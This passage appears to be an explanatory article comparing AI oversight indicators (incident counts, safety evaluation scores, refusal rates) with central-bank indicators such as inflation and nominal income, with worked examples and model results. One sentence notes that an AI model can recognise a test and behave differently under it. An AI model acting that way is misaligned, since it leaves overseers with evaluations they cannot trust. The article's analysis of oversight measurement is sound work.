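# Choosing AI oversight indicators that stay informative when the type of shock changes

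## What does it mean for an indicator to give the wrong signal?

An indicator is a number that people watch because they think it tracks something important that they cannot observe directly. Central banks, for example, watch inflation. The people who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) use newer indicators: counts of incidents in which AI did harm, scores on safety tests, and the share of requests that a model refuses. Any of these can mislead when conditions change. A rise that usually accompanies trouble may for a time accompany an improvement, and an official who reacts to it in the usual way will make matters worse.

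Suppose reported AI incidents double in a year. One official concludes that the systems have become more dangerous and drafts stricter rules. A second official notes that far more people used AI that year and more journalists wrote about it, and concludes that the systems are no more dangerous than before and may even be safer. The figure is consistent with both conclusions. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four explanations that fit such a doubling (more frequent failures, better reporting, better detection, and wider deployment) and argues that the count alone is not enough to tell them apart.

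The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Booth (2026), in TIME, cited the database's growth as evidence that AI's potential to cause harm "has become clearer." But in early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a tracker run by an intergovernmental economic organisation, showed that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seemed to be getting more media attention.

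### What the number stands for

Every indicator is used to estimate a hidden condition and inform a decision. Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to promote maximum employment and stable prices. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) describes the maximum level of employment as "not directly measurable" and sets no figure for it. The bank's policy committee looks at a range of indicators instead. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026) mentions the unemployment rate, payroll employment and the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people. The hidden condition is the gap between actual and maximum employment, and the decision is where to set interest rates.

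A shock is an outside change that moves the indicator, the hidden condition, or both. Some shocks move only the indicator. In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report such problems internally. Such a process can raise the number of known incidents even if the models' behavior hasn't changed.

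Whether an indicator gives the wrong signal depends on the hidden condition it is meant to track and the decision it informs. Suppose a chatbot has 100 harmful incidents in 10 million conversations one year and 200 in 40 million the next. Total harm has doubled, but harm per use, meaning harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which they could have occurred, has halved. A charity that helps victims needs to know the total, so the rising incident count is a good guide for it. A regulator deciding whether the chatbot has become too unreliable to stay on sale needs to know harm per use, and for that decision the count has moved in the wrong direction.

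### Random error and sign reversal

Most people who distrust a statistic suspect random error. In Brookings' *Alternatives to the Fed’s 2 percent inflation target*, William Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, says that measured inflation always fluctuates randomly around its underlying trend, so even a central bank doing its job exceedingly well will rarely see exactly 2 percent. Such errors are too high as often as too low, and averaging reduces them. If they are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*, so averaging a year of monthly readings cuts it to a little under a third.

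If incidents occurred independently, chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 233 by about 15, a count of 362 by about 19, and the difference between them by about 24. The actual difference was 129. Real incidents come in clusters, since one scandal often prompts several reports, and that widens the margin somewhat. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation of the rise. All four of Santoro's explanations remain possible after chance is ruled out.

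An indicator with a steady bias can still show trends. The human editors of the AI Incident Database produce good records, but Stanford HAI notes that their coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. If that lean never changed, the count would be too low every year but would still rise and fall with the true number. However, the lean does change. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 records that the database gained between February and April 2026, and explains that much of the work went into finding incidents that earlier searches had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. A reader who assumed that the new records were all new events would mistake wider searching for a rise in AI incidents.

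Sign reversal is a different fault. It occurs when the indicator *x* and the hidden condition *h* normally rise and fall together, but a shock moves them in opposite directions. If they normally move in opposite directions, a shock that moves them together does the same harm. Averaging doesn't help, because if the shock lasts twelve months, all twelve readings are wrong in the same direction. Their average is more precise, which makes the observer more confident in a false conclusion.

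Responding cautiously, the usual remedy for a noisy indicator, also fails when the indicator's sign reverses. An official who knows that a reading contains random error can respond by half, or wait for the next reading, and will still push in the right direction on average. After a sign reversal, a cautious response is a smaller push in the wrong direction, and the official would have done better to ignore the indicator. To tell whether an indicator can reverse sign, the official has to know which way each kind of shock moves *x* and which way it moves *h*.

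### Inflation, nominal income and two kinds of shock

Economists have argued over a case of this for decades, and following them takes only a few terms. Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Real output is the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Nominal income, or nominal gross domestic product (nominal GDP), is the money value of that output, so it equals the price level multiplied by the quantity. For small changes the growth rates simply add:

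growth of nominal income ≈ inflation + growth of real output

With inflation at 2 percent and real growth at 2.5 percent, nominal income grows by about 4.5 percent.

A central bank influences all three mainly through interest rates. When it raises them (tightening), borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and the pressure on prices eases. When it lowers them (loosening), spending and inflation pick up. Hunter (2026), an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, stresses in *Understanding Supply Shocks and Their Implications for Monetary Policy* that interest rates are a tool for managing demand and cannot make the economy materially more productive.

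A demand shock is a change in total spending, and it moves prices and output in the same direction. In Hunter's example, confidence rises, people spend more, the economy runs beyond its sustainable capacity, and inflation climbs. The central bank then tightens policy, which eases both problems. CORE Econ's *Macroeconomic policy*, a unit of an online textbook, describes the opposite case, in which spending falls, inflation drops below its target, and the central bank cuts interest rates to revive demand. In both cases, an official who looked only at inflation would make the right choice.

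A supply shock is a change in the ability to produce, and it moves prices and output in opposite directions. If oil becomes scarce, for example, costs and prices rise, and households and businesses buy less because they have less left to spend. The central bank then has a reason to raise interest rates, because inflation is higher, and a reason to cut them, because activity is weaker. CORE Econ calls this a dilemma, because the bank can bring inflation back to target only through policies that reduce output and employment. Some supply shocks are welcome, such as a bumper harvest that makes food cheaper and lifts activity for a while.

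After the oil shock, inflation is high while the economy is slack, so it gives the opposite of the correct signal about whether the economy is running too hot. A bank could allow for this if it knew which kind of shock had struck, but it often does not. According to an article in City Journal, the two kinds are difficult to distinguish in real time, and Hunter cites research at the Australian bank which found that they can be hard to separate even with hindsight. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, hit spending and production at once.

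An inflation target is a commitment to bring inflation back to a stated rate. The Federal Reserve's target is 2 percent a year over the longer run, measured by a price index for what households consume. The simplest rule is to tighten policy when inflation is above the target and loosen it when inflation is below, but no sensible central bank follows that rule mechanically. The Federal Reserve also has an employment goal, and when the two goals conflict it takes what it calls a "balanced approach", weighing how far inflation and employment are from their goals and how long each will take to return.

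Under a nominal income target, a central bank commits to a growth rate or path for the money value of output, however that growth divides between prices and quantities. Brookings uses 4.5 percent a year as an illustration. The bank tightens policy if nominal income grows faster than that and loosens it if growth is slower. The economist James Meade proposed the idea in 1977, and no central bank has formally adopted it.

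Supporters of targeting nominal income disagree over whether to target its growth rate or its level. Suppose the target is 4.5 percent growth a year, and nominal income starts at 100 but grows only 1.5 percent in the first year, to 101.5. Under a growth target, the central bank ignores the shortfall and aims for 4.5 percent growth in the second year. Under a level target, it aims for about 109.2, the level that two years of 4.5 percent growth would have reached, which requires 7.6 percent growth in the second year.

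Suppose inflation is 5 percent while real output shrinks by half a percent, so that nominal income grows by about 4.5 percent. A central bank that mechanically followed a 2 percent inflation target would raise interest rates sharply. A bank with a 4.5 percent target for nominal income growth would leave rates unchanged without first having to work out what had caused the inflation, which is much of the appeal of such a target. One drawback is that early estimates of nominal income are imprecise. Brookings puts the mean revision to nominal GDP, between the first estimate and the one two months later, at more than 1.2 percentage points. Replacing one indicator with another can therefore remove a sign reversal but add random error.

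### Three numbers for AI

An incident count is the number of harmful events involving AI that a tracker records in a given period. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, whereas the OECD uses language models to sort news reports. The OECD's monthly total of incidents reached 435 in January 2026. The events vary widely, and entries dated 1 December 2026 included a breach of Canadian government networks and faked photographs of two South Korean actors. The OECD offers the results as evidence for policymakers deciding which uses of AI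 need rules.

An evaluation tests what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). The score is often the percentage of test items on which the model succeeds or behaves as it should. Developers publish scores for their own models, outside evaluators publish others, and both use scores to judge whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs. Stanford HAI compared seven prominent models and found that almost all the developers reported results on the standard capability tests, but most results were missing for a list of safety and fairness tests. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the safety and fairness tests. Developers do run safety tests internally, but they seldom disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

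The refusal rate is the share of requests, in a test set or in live use, that a model declines. Developers hold the live figures and choose what to publish, and Stanford HAI found that they vary widely in whether and how they report on safety refusals. Developers use the rate to make a choice a little like a central bank's. They strengthen a model's safeguards if it refuses too few dangerous requests and relax them if it refuses too many harmless ones.

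Applying the monetary lesson to these three numbers is an argument by analogy. Central banking provides a well-studied example of the fault, but only evidence about the AI indicators themselves can show whether they share it. The analogy could fail in at least two ways. First, statisticians can split the growth of nominal income into changes in prices and changes in quantities. The matching step for AI would be to split a count of harms into the amount of use and the harm per use, but Santoro finds that this is feasible for self-driving cars, where regulators know the miles driven, and in hardly any other field. Second, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas prices do not change because a statistician is collecting them.

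## Which shocks make inflation, or nominal income, the wrong signal?

The example economy has 2 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth, so nominal income grows by 4 percent. The central bank is content with all three rates and treats them as its baseline. Employment is steady, and output can grow by 2 percent a year because each worker produces 2 percent more. The table shows how a single shock changes the three rates in the year it hits, and what an official who followed only one indicator would do.

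| | Inflation | Real growth | Nominal income growth | Official watching inflation | Official watching nominal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 2% | 4% | hold | hold |
| Demand surge | 4% | 4% | 8% | tighten | tighten |
| Supply failure | 4% | 0% | 4% | tighten | hold |
| Productivity boom | 0% | 4% | 4% | loosen | hold |

In the demand surge, both officials tighten policy, and both are right.

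In the supply failure, capacity stops growing, perhaps because of a drought or an oil embargo. Total spending rises by its usual 4 percent, but the whole increase comes from higher prices. The official watching inflation still raises interest rates. With no real growth, getting inflation back to 2 percent means halving the growth of nominal income. Because prices respond slowly, part of that slowdown would be a fall in output, and the year might end with 3 percent inflation and output down by 1 percent. In the productivity boom, prices are flat, so the official watching inflation makes the opposite mistake and cuts interest rates in an economy that is already growing at twice its normal pace.

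Holding steady is right in the last two rows if the hidden condition is the balance between spending and what the economy can produce. If the bank's only duty were to keep prices stable, 4 percent inflation would be the harm itself rather than a sign of it, and the official watching nominal income would be the one who missed it.

Much of nominal income's appeal comes from how wages behave. If employment and workers' share of income do not change, money wages grow as fast as nominal income. They therefore rise by 4 percent in the baseline, the supply failure and the productivity boom, while their purchasing power rises by 2 percent, zero and 4 percent respectively. Employers rarely change wages and hardly ever cut them. A policy that lets money wages keep growing at 4 percent while prices adjust avoids the need for wage adjustments, which are the hardest kind for labour markets to make.

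However, nominal income growth is exactly 4 percent in the two supply rows only because of the numbers chosen. If customers cut back sharply when prices rise, a supply failure might bring 3 percent inflation and a 1 percent fall in output. Nominal income would grow by 2 percent, and an official watching it would loosen policy. If customers kept buying, inflation might reach 5 percent with no real growth, so nominal income would grow by 5 percent and the same official would tighten a little. A bank that targets nominal income would try to return its growth to 4 percent in either case, but a bank that only watches it cannot assume that growth will stay at 4 percent after a supply shock.

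### From the money stock to nominal income

The idea that the best variable to hold steady depends on where shocks come from is older than the argument over inflation targets. Poole (1970), in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model*, asked whether a central bank should fix the quantity of money and let interest rates move, or fix the interest rate and let the quantity of money move. It cannot fix both. In a world without surprises the choice would not matter, since a given quantity of money would always go with the same interest rate. Poole added surprises to a two-equation model:

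Y = a₀ + a₁r + u

M = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂r + v

Here Y is income, r is the interest rate and M is the quantity of money. Higher interest rates reduce spending and the amount of money people want to hold, so a₁ and b₂ are negative. Higher income makes people want to hold more money, so b₁ is positive. The term u is a shock to spending, and v is a shock to the demand for money. The bank wants to minimize the average squared distance between income and its full-employment level.

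If people decide to spend more, a fixed interest rate does nothing to restrain them, and income rises by the full amount of the shock, u. If the quantity of money is fixed instead, higher income makes people want more money than there is, so interest rates rise and dampen the spending. If people simply want to hold more cash, a fixed quantity of money again makes interest rates rise, but this time the rise depresses spending that had not increased. With a fixed interest rate, the central bank supplies the extra cash and income does not change.

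Suppose a₁ and b₂ are both −1, b₁ is 1, and the two shocks are uncorrelated. The expected loss is then σᵤ² if the bank fixes the interest rate and (σᵤ² + σᵥ²)/4 if it fixes the quantity of money, where σᵤ² is the variance of the spending shock and σᵥ² is the variance of the money-demand shock. Fixing money is better unless the money-demand variance is more than three times the spending variance. Poole pointed out that the better choice "may vary over time" as the coefficients and variances change, and proved that a policy linking the two instruments in the right ratio is never worse than fixing either one. The bank faces this choice because income figures arrive late, whereas it can see money and interest rates all the time.

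About 25 years later, Poole, in *Monetary Aggregates Targeting in a Low-Inflation Economy*, complained that economists who wanted the Federal Reserve to control an interest rate argued almost entirely from the faults of the money measures, while the interest rate itself had received little study. The complaint applies to any debate over indicators, because showing that one indicator fails under a certain shock is not evidence that its rival works under other shocks.

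Money demand did turn out to be unstable. *Monetary Policy Instruments* (1989), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, noted that many central banks had recently moved away from targeting quantities of money. Nominal income was a natural successor because of an accounting identity:

money × velocity = nominal income

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average unit of money pays for newly produced goods and services. If a central bank holds money growth steady, any change in velocity directly changes nominal income. Meade, and a few years later the American economist James Tobin, proposed targeting nominal income instead, so that the bank would offset changes in velocity. Rudebusch (2002) observes in *Assessing Nominal Income Rules for Monetary Policy with Model and Data Uncertainty* that the two strategies are much the same as long as velocity is stable.

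Even this early comparison depended on what economists assumed about supply. West (1986), in *Targeting Nominal Income*, judged the two targets by how steady they would keep output, and found that nominal income was preferable if and only if a certain elasticity of demand exceeded one. Two years earlier, Charles Bean had used a different account of supply and a different objective, and found that the opposite condition was sufficient for preferring nominal income. Hall and Mankiw (1994), in *Nominal Income Targeting*, simulated how the American economy would have fared if the Federal Reserve had committed to a nominal income target. They found that the main benefit would have been steadier prices and inflation, which is a little surprising because the policy is promoted for letting inflation move.

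The modern case for targeting nominal GDP centres on supply shocks. Sumner (2014), in *Nominal GDP Targeting*, explains it with textbook supply and demand curves and stresses that wages are slow to adjust. Beckworth and Hendrickson (2020), in *Nominal GDP Targeting and the Taylor Rule on an Even Playing Field*, point out that a central bank with this target need not identify the type of shock in real time. Jeffrey Frankel of Harvard has argued that the target suits middle-income countries especially well, because droughts and swings in world commodity prices hit them harder. *Re-Targeting the Fed*, in National Affairs, argues that nominal GDP growth would have been a better indicator of the severity of the 2008 crisis than inflation was.

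Koenig (2024) argues in *Financial Stability and Nominal GDP Targeting* that the target would also make the financial system less vulnerable to bad supply shocks. Most debts are fixed in money terms. In the supply failure above, borrowers' incomes still grow by 4 percent on average, as they presumably expected when they took out their loans. If the central bank tightened policy until nominal income grew by only 2 percent, some borrowers would default.

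### Measuring the damage shock by shock

These arguments establish which way each indicator errs but not how much harm the errors do. *On the Desirability of Nominal GDP Targeting* (Garín, Lester and Sims, 2015) measures that harm with a New Keynesian model, the type that most central banks use. Its main feature is sticky prices and wages, which firms and workers can reset only occasionally. In the basic version, a randomly chosen quarter of prices and a quarter of wages can be reset every three months, so each changes about once a year.

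The economy faces a supply shock, which changes productivity (how much each hour of work yields), and a demand shock, which changes how much households value the present and so how eager they are to spend. Garín and colleagues sized the shocks so that each accounts for half of the variation in output. They then compared policies by how much extra consumption households would need in every period to be as well off as in an imaginary economy where all prices and wages adjust immediately. A loss of 1 means households would need 1 percent more consumption.

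The nominal income policy keeps nominal GDP constant, and the inflation policy keeps inflation at zero every quarter. For comparison, the table below includes a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate based on inflation and output and describes the behavior of actual central banks fairly well.

| Loss, as a percentage of consumption | Nominal income | Strict inflation | Taylor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
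| Sticky prices and wages, both shocks | 0.03 | 20.37 | 0.29 |
| Sticky prices and wages, demand shocks only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Sticky prices and wages, productivity shocks only | 0.06 | 45.07 | 0.27 |
| Sticky prices, flexible wages, both shocks | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Sticky prices, flexible wages, productivity shocks only | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With demand shocks alone, the loss under both targets is zero to four decimal places. A change in households' eagerness to spend does not alter what this economy would produce if prices and wages were flexible, so steadying prices, output or a mixture of the two amounts to the same policy. The losses are exactly zero partly because the model is simple and has no investment in machines or buildings. But the result matches the demand surge in the worked example, where either official would have made the right decision.

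With productivity shocks alone, the loss is 0.06 under a nominal income target and 45.07 under a strict inflation target. If productivity falls by 1 percent, the purchasing power of wages has to fall by 1 percent too. Under the nominal income target, output falls by 1 percent and prices rise by about 1 percent, while employment and money wages stay the same. Under the strict inflation target, prices can't rise, so money wages have to fall instead. Only 25 percent of wages can change in any quarter, so the central bank has to cause a slump to push them down quickly enough. The wages that change also get out of line with those that don't, and firms inefficiently shift work from more expensive employees to cheaper ones.

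A loss of 45 percent of consumption is far too large to be a realistic estimate of the loss from inflation targeting. The test uses a strict target, which the bank must hit every quarter, whatever happens to jobs. In practice, central banks use a flexible version, and Csermely and Toth (2013), writing for Hungary's central bank, concluded that a nominal GDP target would bring no tangible benefit over it.

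The size of the figure also depends on choices that Garín and colleagues made. To isolate productivity shocks, they switched off the demand shocks and enlarged the productivity shocks until output varied as much as before, which roughly doubled the losses. Wage stickiness matters far more. If 50% of wages change each quarter instead of 25%, the loss from strict inflation targeting with both shocks present drops from 20.37 to 0.86. The Taylor rule is a fairer comparison than strict inflation targeting, and nominal income targeting's advantage over it under productivity shocks is 0.06 to 0.27.

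*On the Desirability of Nominal GDP Targeting* (Garín, Lester and Sims, 2016), the later version of the paper, also reports results from a larger model with investment, government spending and consumer habits, fitted to American data from 1984 to 2007. The loss is 0.11 for nominal income targeting, 0.24 for the Taylor rule and 0.86 for strict inflation targeting. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, the difference between nominal income targeting and the Taylor rule is worth about $70 a year.

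Strict inflation targeting again does the most harm under productivity shocks, with a loss of 1.77 against 0.11 for nominal income targeting. The gap is much narrower for shocks to investment (0.13 against 0.09) and to households' eagerness to spend (0.34 against 0.20). For government spending shocks, nominal income is the worse target, at 0.55 against 0.48, and the Taylor rule beats both at 0.11. Nominal income targeting probably does worse here because extra government spending raises the output this economy would produce even with flexible prices. If output should rise but nominal income isn't allowed to, prices have to fall. Garín and colleagues warn that supply and demand shocks are harder to tell apart once a model includes capital, and their government spending result is an example. The shock moves prices and output in the same direction, as a demand shock should, yet nominal income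 targeting still performs badly. They estimate that this shock is a minor source of fluctuations, so it has little effect on the overall ranking.

A third policy, holding output at the level that flexible prices and wages would produce, did better than targeting nominal income in both models, and its loss was only 0.03 in the larger one. But nobody can observe that level directly, and if the bank's estimate of it is noisy enough, targeting nominal income does better.

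### Flexible wages and shocks without a trade-off

The last two rows of the table come from the same basic model, except that every wage can adjust at once. Strict inflation targeting now loses nothing, while nominal income targeting loses 0.04, or 0.08 if all the shocks are to productivity. When productivity falls by 1 percent, money wages can immediately drop by 1 percent without harm, so prices don't need to change. A nominal income target requires prices to rise anyway, to offset the fall in output. Since only one in four firms can reset its prices in a given quarter, some goods become more expensive relative to others for no good reason, and customers buy the wrong mix.

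So the best response to the same supply shock is to let prices rise if wages are sticky and to keep prices stable if wages are flexible. In the basic model, targeting nominal income works better than strict inflation targeting when more than about 30 percent of wages stay unchanged from one quarter to the next, however sticky prices are. At that threshold, the average wage lasts a little over four months. Wages last about a year in the U.S. data that Garín and colleagues used for the larger model, which is well above the threshold. A country where contracts raise wages every month might fall below it.

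Targeting nominal income when wages are flexible loses a few hundredths of a percent of consumption, while strict inflation targeting when wages are sticky loses far more. An official unsure how sticky wages are has reason to prefer nominal income, because its worst-case loss is smaller. The gap between nominal income targeting and the Taylor rule is narrower. With flexible wages and only productivity shocks, the Taylor rule loses 0.02 percent of consumption, a quarter of the loss under nominal income targeting.

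Jensen (2002), in *Targeting Nominal Income Growth or Inflation?*, reached a similar division with a different argument. Jensen's model has sticky prices but not sticky wages, so it doesn't rely on the argument about money wages. Inflation targeting is better when, for most shocks, the policy that steadies inflation also steadies output. When most shocks force the central bank to trade one against the other, targeting the growth of nominal income may be better, because it makes policy depend on the past.

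This dependence helps in the worked example. Suppose that after the year of 4 percent inflation and no growth, output recovers and grows by 3 percent the next year. A bank with a 4 percent nominal income target then has to hold inflation to 1 percent. Firms that expect this have less reason to raise prices sharply in the first year, so the shock does less damage from the start. Under an inflation target, the bank would aim for 2 percent in the second year regardless, and firms would not have this reason for restraint. Jensen points out a seemingly paradoxical consequence, that inflation targeting may compare less well with nominal income targeting the more a society dislikes inflation.

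### What delays do to a nominal income target

Jensen's argument assumes that firms look ahead. If they look back instead, a nominal income target can be dangerous. Ball (1997), in *Efficient Rules for Monetary Policy*, called such targets "not merely inefficient, but disastrous", because they give output and inflation infinite variance in the paper's model. In the published version, Ball (1999) softened this to "highly inefficient".

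The trouble comes from timing. Many economists and central banks believe that a change in interest rates affects output fairly soon and inflation only later. A stripped-down model with that feature needs two equations. Let π be inflation measured from its target, and let y be the percentage by which output exceeds or falls short of capacity. Inflation next year depends on inflation and output this year:

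next year's π = this year's π + α × this year's y

The bank can do nothing about next year's inflation, which this year's events have already settled. It can choose next year's output. To keep nominal income growing at the target rate, it must offset above-target inflation with output that grows more slowly than capacity:

next year's π + (next year's y − this year's y) = 0

Let α equal 1 and start with inflation one point too high and output exactly at capacity. The bank then hits its nominal target in every following year, with these results:

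| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, relative to target | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Output, relative to capacity | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The economy returns to its starting point after six years and repeats the cycle. A smaller and more realistic α makes the cycle longer but never makes it fade, because the roots of the system have a modulus of exactly 1. Each new shock adds another cycle to the old ones, and the swings grow without limit. In year 2 inflation is on target but output is below capacity, so the economy needs lower interest rates. The official watching nominal income sees growth exactly on target, as it is in every year from the first onwards, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

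Bennett McCallum disputed the first of those two equations, a Phillips curve, which relates inflation to the level of economic activity. In Ball's version, inflation depends only on the past. McCallum (1997), in *The alleged instability of nominal income targeting*, replaced this equation with several versions that McCallum considered more plausible, and the instability disappeared. If firms consider expected future inflation when they set prices, a credible target changes their behavior at once, and the delay that drives the cycle shrinks or vanishes. McCallum concluded that Ball's result was fragile and gave almost no basis for rejecting nominal income targets.

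Rudebusch tested the disagreement using a model in which inflation depends partly on expected inflation and partly on past inflation. The weight on expected inflation is 0 in Ball's case and 1 in McCallum's. In American data from 1968 to 1996, the estimated weight was 0.29. Allowing for other economists' estimates, Rudebusch put the plausible range between 0 and 0.6, which is closer to Ball's case than to McCallum's.

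Rudebusch then compared a Taylor rule with two rules that set interest rates according to the growth of nominal output, choosing the best coefficients for each. The loss is the sum of the variances of inflation, output and changes in the interest rate, so the numbers are not comparable with those of Garín and colleagues. With a weight of 0.3 on expectations, the loss was 7.5 under the Taylor rule and 14.4 and 18.0 under the two nominal rules. With a weight of 0.6, the losses were much closer, at 4.9, 6.7 and 5.4. Rudebusch did not find outright instability when expectations had little or no weight, as in Ball's model, because lags in the real economy are longer and more spread out than Ball's model assumes. But one nominal rule, tuned for a weight of 0.6, became unstable if the true weight was below 0.5.

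Rudebusch finds that a Taylor rule performs better than nominal income rules, while Garín and colleagues find the opposite, because their rules and models differ. Rudebusch gave the Taylor rule its best possible coefficients, while Garín and colleagues gave it conventional or estimated ones. Rudebusch's nominal income rules also only respond to nominal growth and do not guarantee that it stays on target. In Garín and colleagues' model, most of nominal income's advantage comes through wages, which have no separate role in Rudebusch's model.

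The case for nominal income also weakens as inflation depends more on its own past, and results from Garín and colleagues hint at how much. When they indexed every price and wage that was not up for change to the previous quarter's inflation, the loss under nominal income targeting nearly tripled, from 0.11 to 0.30, barely below the Taylor rule's 0.32.

McCallum and Nelson's (2000) *Nominal Income Targeting in an Open-Economy Optimizing Model* added foreign trade and slow-changing consumer habits, and still concluded that the target "deserves serious consideration". McCallum also argued, in a passage quoted in *McCallum on NGDP targeting* on Scott Sumner's blog TheMoneyIllusion, that a central bank targeting total spending does not need to know how that spending will divide between prices and output. It therefore does not have to rely on a Phillips curve, the part of macroeconomics on which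 economists agree least. This is true of running the policy from day to day, but the decision to adopt it still depends on a Phillips curve, because the dispute with Ball is about which Phillips curve is correct.

### When trend growth changes

Return to the economy with 2 percent inflation, 2 percent real growth and a 4 percent nominal target. Suppose now that its capacity begins to grow by only 1 percent a year, and goes on doing so, because the workforce is ageing or innovation has slowed. In the first year inflation is still 2 percent and output is in line with capacity, so policy needs no change. But nominal income grows by only 3 percent, and the official watching it loosens policy. Looser policy cannot produce lasting growth that the economy has no capacity for. It raises inflation instead, until inflation reaches 3 percent and nominal income is growing by 4 percent again:

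4% nominal growth − 1% trend real growth = 3% inflation

From then on, the official watching nominal income sees no problem, but after ten years prices are about 10 percent higher than they would have been with 2 percent inflation. The official watching inflation was wrong about the supply failure and the productivity boom, but would have been right here to hold steady in the first year and then resist the rise in inflation that followed. If trend growth rose to 3 percent instead, the same nominal income target would pull inflation down to 1 percent.

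The figures from Garín and colleagues do not include this loss because their models assume no trend growth, as is conventional, and productivity always eventually returns to its old level. Central banks, however, have had to build guesses about trend growth into their numbers. According to Rudebusch, the European Central Bank set a reference value of 4½ percent a year for growth in the money supply. It added its goal of inflation below 2 percent to a forecast of 2 to 2½ percent for trend growth, then made a small allowance for falling velocity. If the trend growth forecast is one percentage point too high, so is the reference value.

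Advocates of nominal GDP level targeting know this objection. An early version of Beckworth's guide to the policy lists changes in potential output first among "fears" about it, and the Mercatus Center version has an appendix that works through temporary and permanent supply shocks separately. An advocate can reply that steady inflation of 3 percent does little more harm than steady inflation of 2 percent, or that the central bank can revise its target every few years. The first reply is somewhat persuasive for a central bank that views its duties broadly, but less so for one that has promised the public 2 percent inflation.

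A central bank that targets nominal income does not have to tell a supply shock from a demand shock, but it still has to tell a temporary supply shock from a lasting one, because revising the target requires an estimate of trend growth. In the year of the supply failure, real growth drops from 2 percent to zero. If it returns to 2 percent the next year, the official watching nominal income was right to do nothing, but if it settles at 1 percent, the 4 percent target is already out of date. The first year's figures are the same in both cases. Billi (2016) compared a nominal GDP level target with a strict price-level target in a model where interest rates cannot go below zero. The nominal GDP target may do better when inflation shocks are purely temporary, because prices and output each absorb part of the shock, but the price-level target may do better when supply and demand shocks persist.

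## How have central banks coped when the type of shock was unclear?

Each official in the worked example follows one number mechanically. Real central banks watch many numbers, but they too have to set an interest rate before they know what is causing inflation. Energy prices jumped in all four episodes below, which affects the comparison between inflation and nominal income.

Consumer prices cover whatever households buy, including imports, while nominal income covers only what the economy produces. When oil becomes more expensive in an oil-importing region such as the euro area, consumer prices rise at once, but the price of domestic output may hardly change. In 2008, euro area consumer prices rose by more than 3 percent and the prices of domestic output by about 2 percent. Higher prices for imported energy therefore distort nominal income less than they distort consumer price inflation,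 even before the central bank responds.

### 2008: a rise in Frankfurt and a hold in Washington

On 3 July 2008 the European Central Bank (ECB) raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point, to 4.25 percent. Consumer prices had risen 4.0 percent in the year to June. In *Introductory statement with Q&A*, the bank's president and vice-president, Trichet and Papademos (2008), blamed most of this on world energy and food prices and expected weak growth in the second quarter. They raised the rate anyway because they feared second-round effects, in which workers and firms respond to expensive energy by pushing up wages and other prices. They also noted that the money supply was growing by more than 10 percent a year and bank loans to firms by 14.2 percent.

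A journalist asked how the ECB could be so sure that growth would continue. Its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, pointed to the strong lending figures and said that the ECB had "only one needle in our compass", the risk to price stability. Lending to firms is a poor guide to whether growth will continue, because it tends to start falling after the economy does.

Nominal income was less alarming than inflation. In early 2008 it was growing by about 4 percent a year, close to the rate implied by trend growth plus the ECB's inflation goal. An official watching it would have seen no reason to raise interest rates, but also no sign of a slump. The euro area was already entering a recession, and its nominal income fell by about 3.5 percent in 2009. The ECB reversed course in October 2008 and had cut its main rate to 1 percent by May 2009.

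The Federal Reserve met on 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. US consumer prices had risen by more than 5 percent over the previous year. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) acknowledged that financial strains had increased and the labor market had weakened, but it gave equal weight to the risk of inflation, and all ten voting members agreed to hold the target interest rate at 2 percent. By 16 December, the Federal Reserve had cut the target to a range of 0 to ¼ percent, according to its records. In July 2009, consumer prices were lower than a year earlier.

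On today's figures, US nominal income in the third quarter of 2008 was only about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, less than half its usual growth. That supports the claim in National Affairs that nominal income was the better indicator of the crisis. However, the committee did not have that figure in September. Its latest data covered April to June, when the economy looked healthier, and the first estimate for the third quarter came out at the end of October.

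### 2011: two rises before a recession

The ECB raised its main rate again in April 2011, from 1 to 1.25 percent. Inflation was 2.6 percent, and Trichet and Constâncio (2011), in *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, again attributed the recent increase largely to commodity prices. In 2008 the bank had presented rapid money growth as confirmation of the threat to prices, but now the broad money supply was growing by only 2.0 percent a year and loans to firms by 0.6 percent. The bank conceded that monetary expansion was moderate, but argued that the money people had built up before the crisis could still feed inflation.

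The ECB raised rates by another quarter point in July, when inflation was 2.7 percent. Trichet and Constâncio's *Introductory statement* of July 2011 reported that growth had slowed in the second quarter. ECB staff expected inflation of between 1.1 and 2.3 percent in 2012, according to the text published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements). A journalist pointed out that the middle of this range was below the bank's goal of just under 2 percent, and asked whether that made further rises less necessary. Trichet replied that the forecast already assumed the rate rises that markets were expecting. His reply was logically sound, because a forecast of low inflation doesn't prove that a rise is unnecessary if the forecast assumes the rise. But it left outsiders with no figure for what inflation would be if the bank left rates unchanged.

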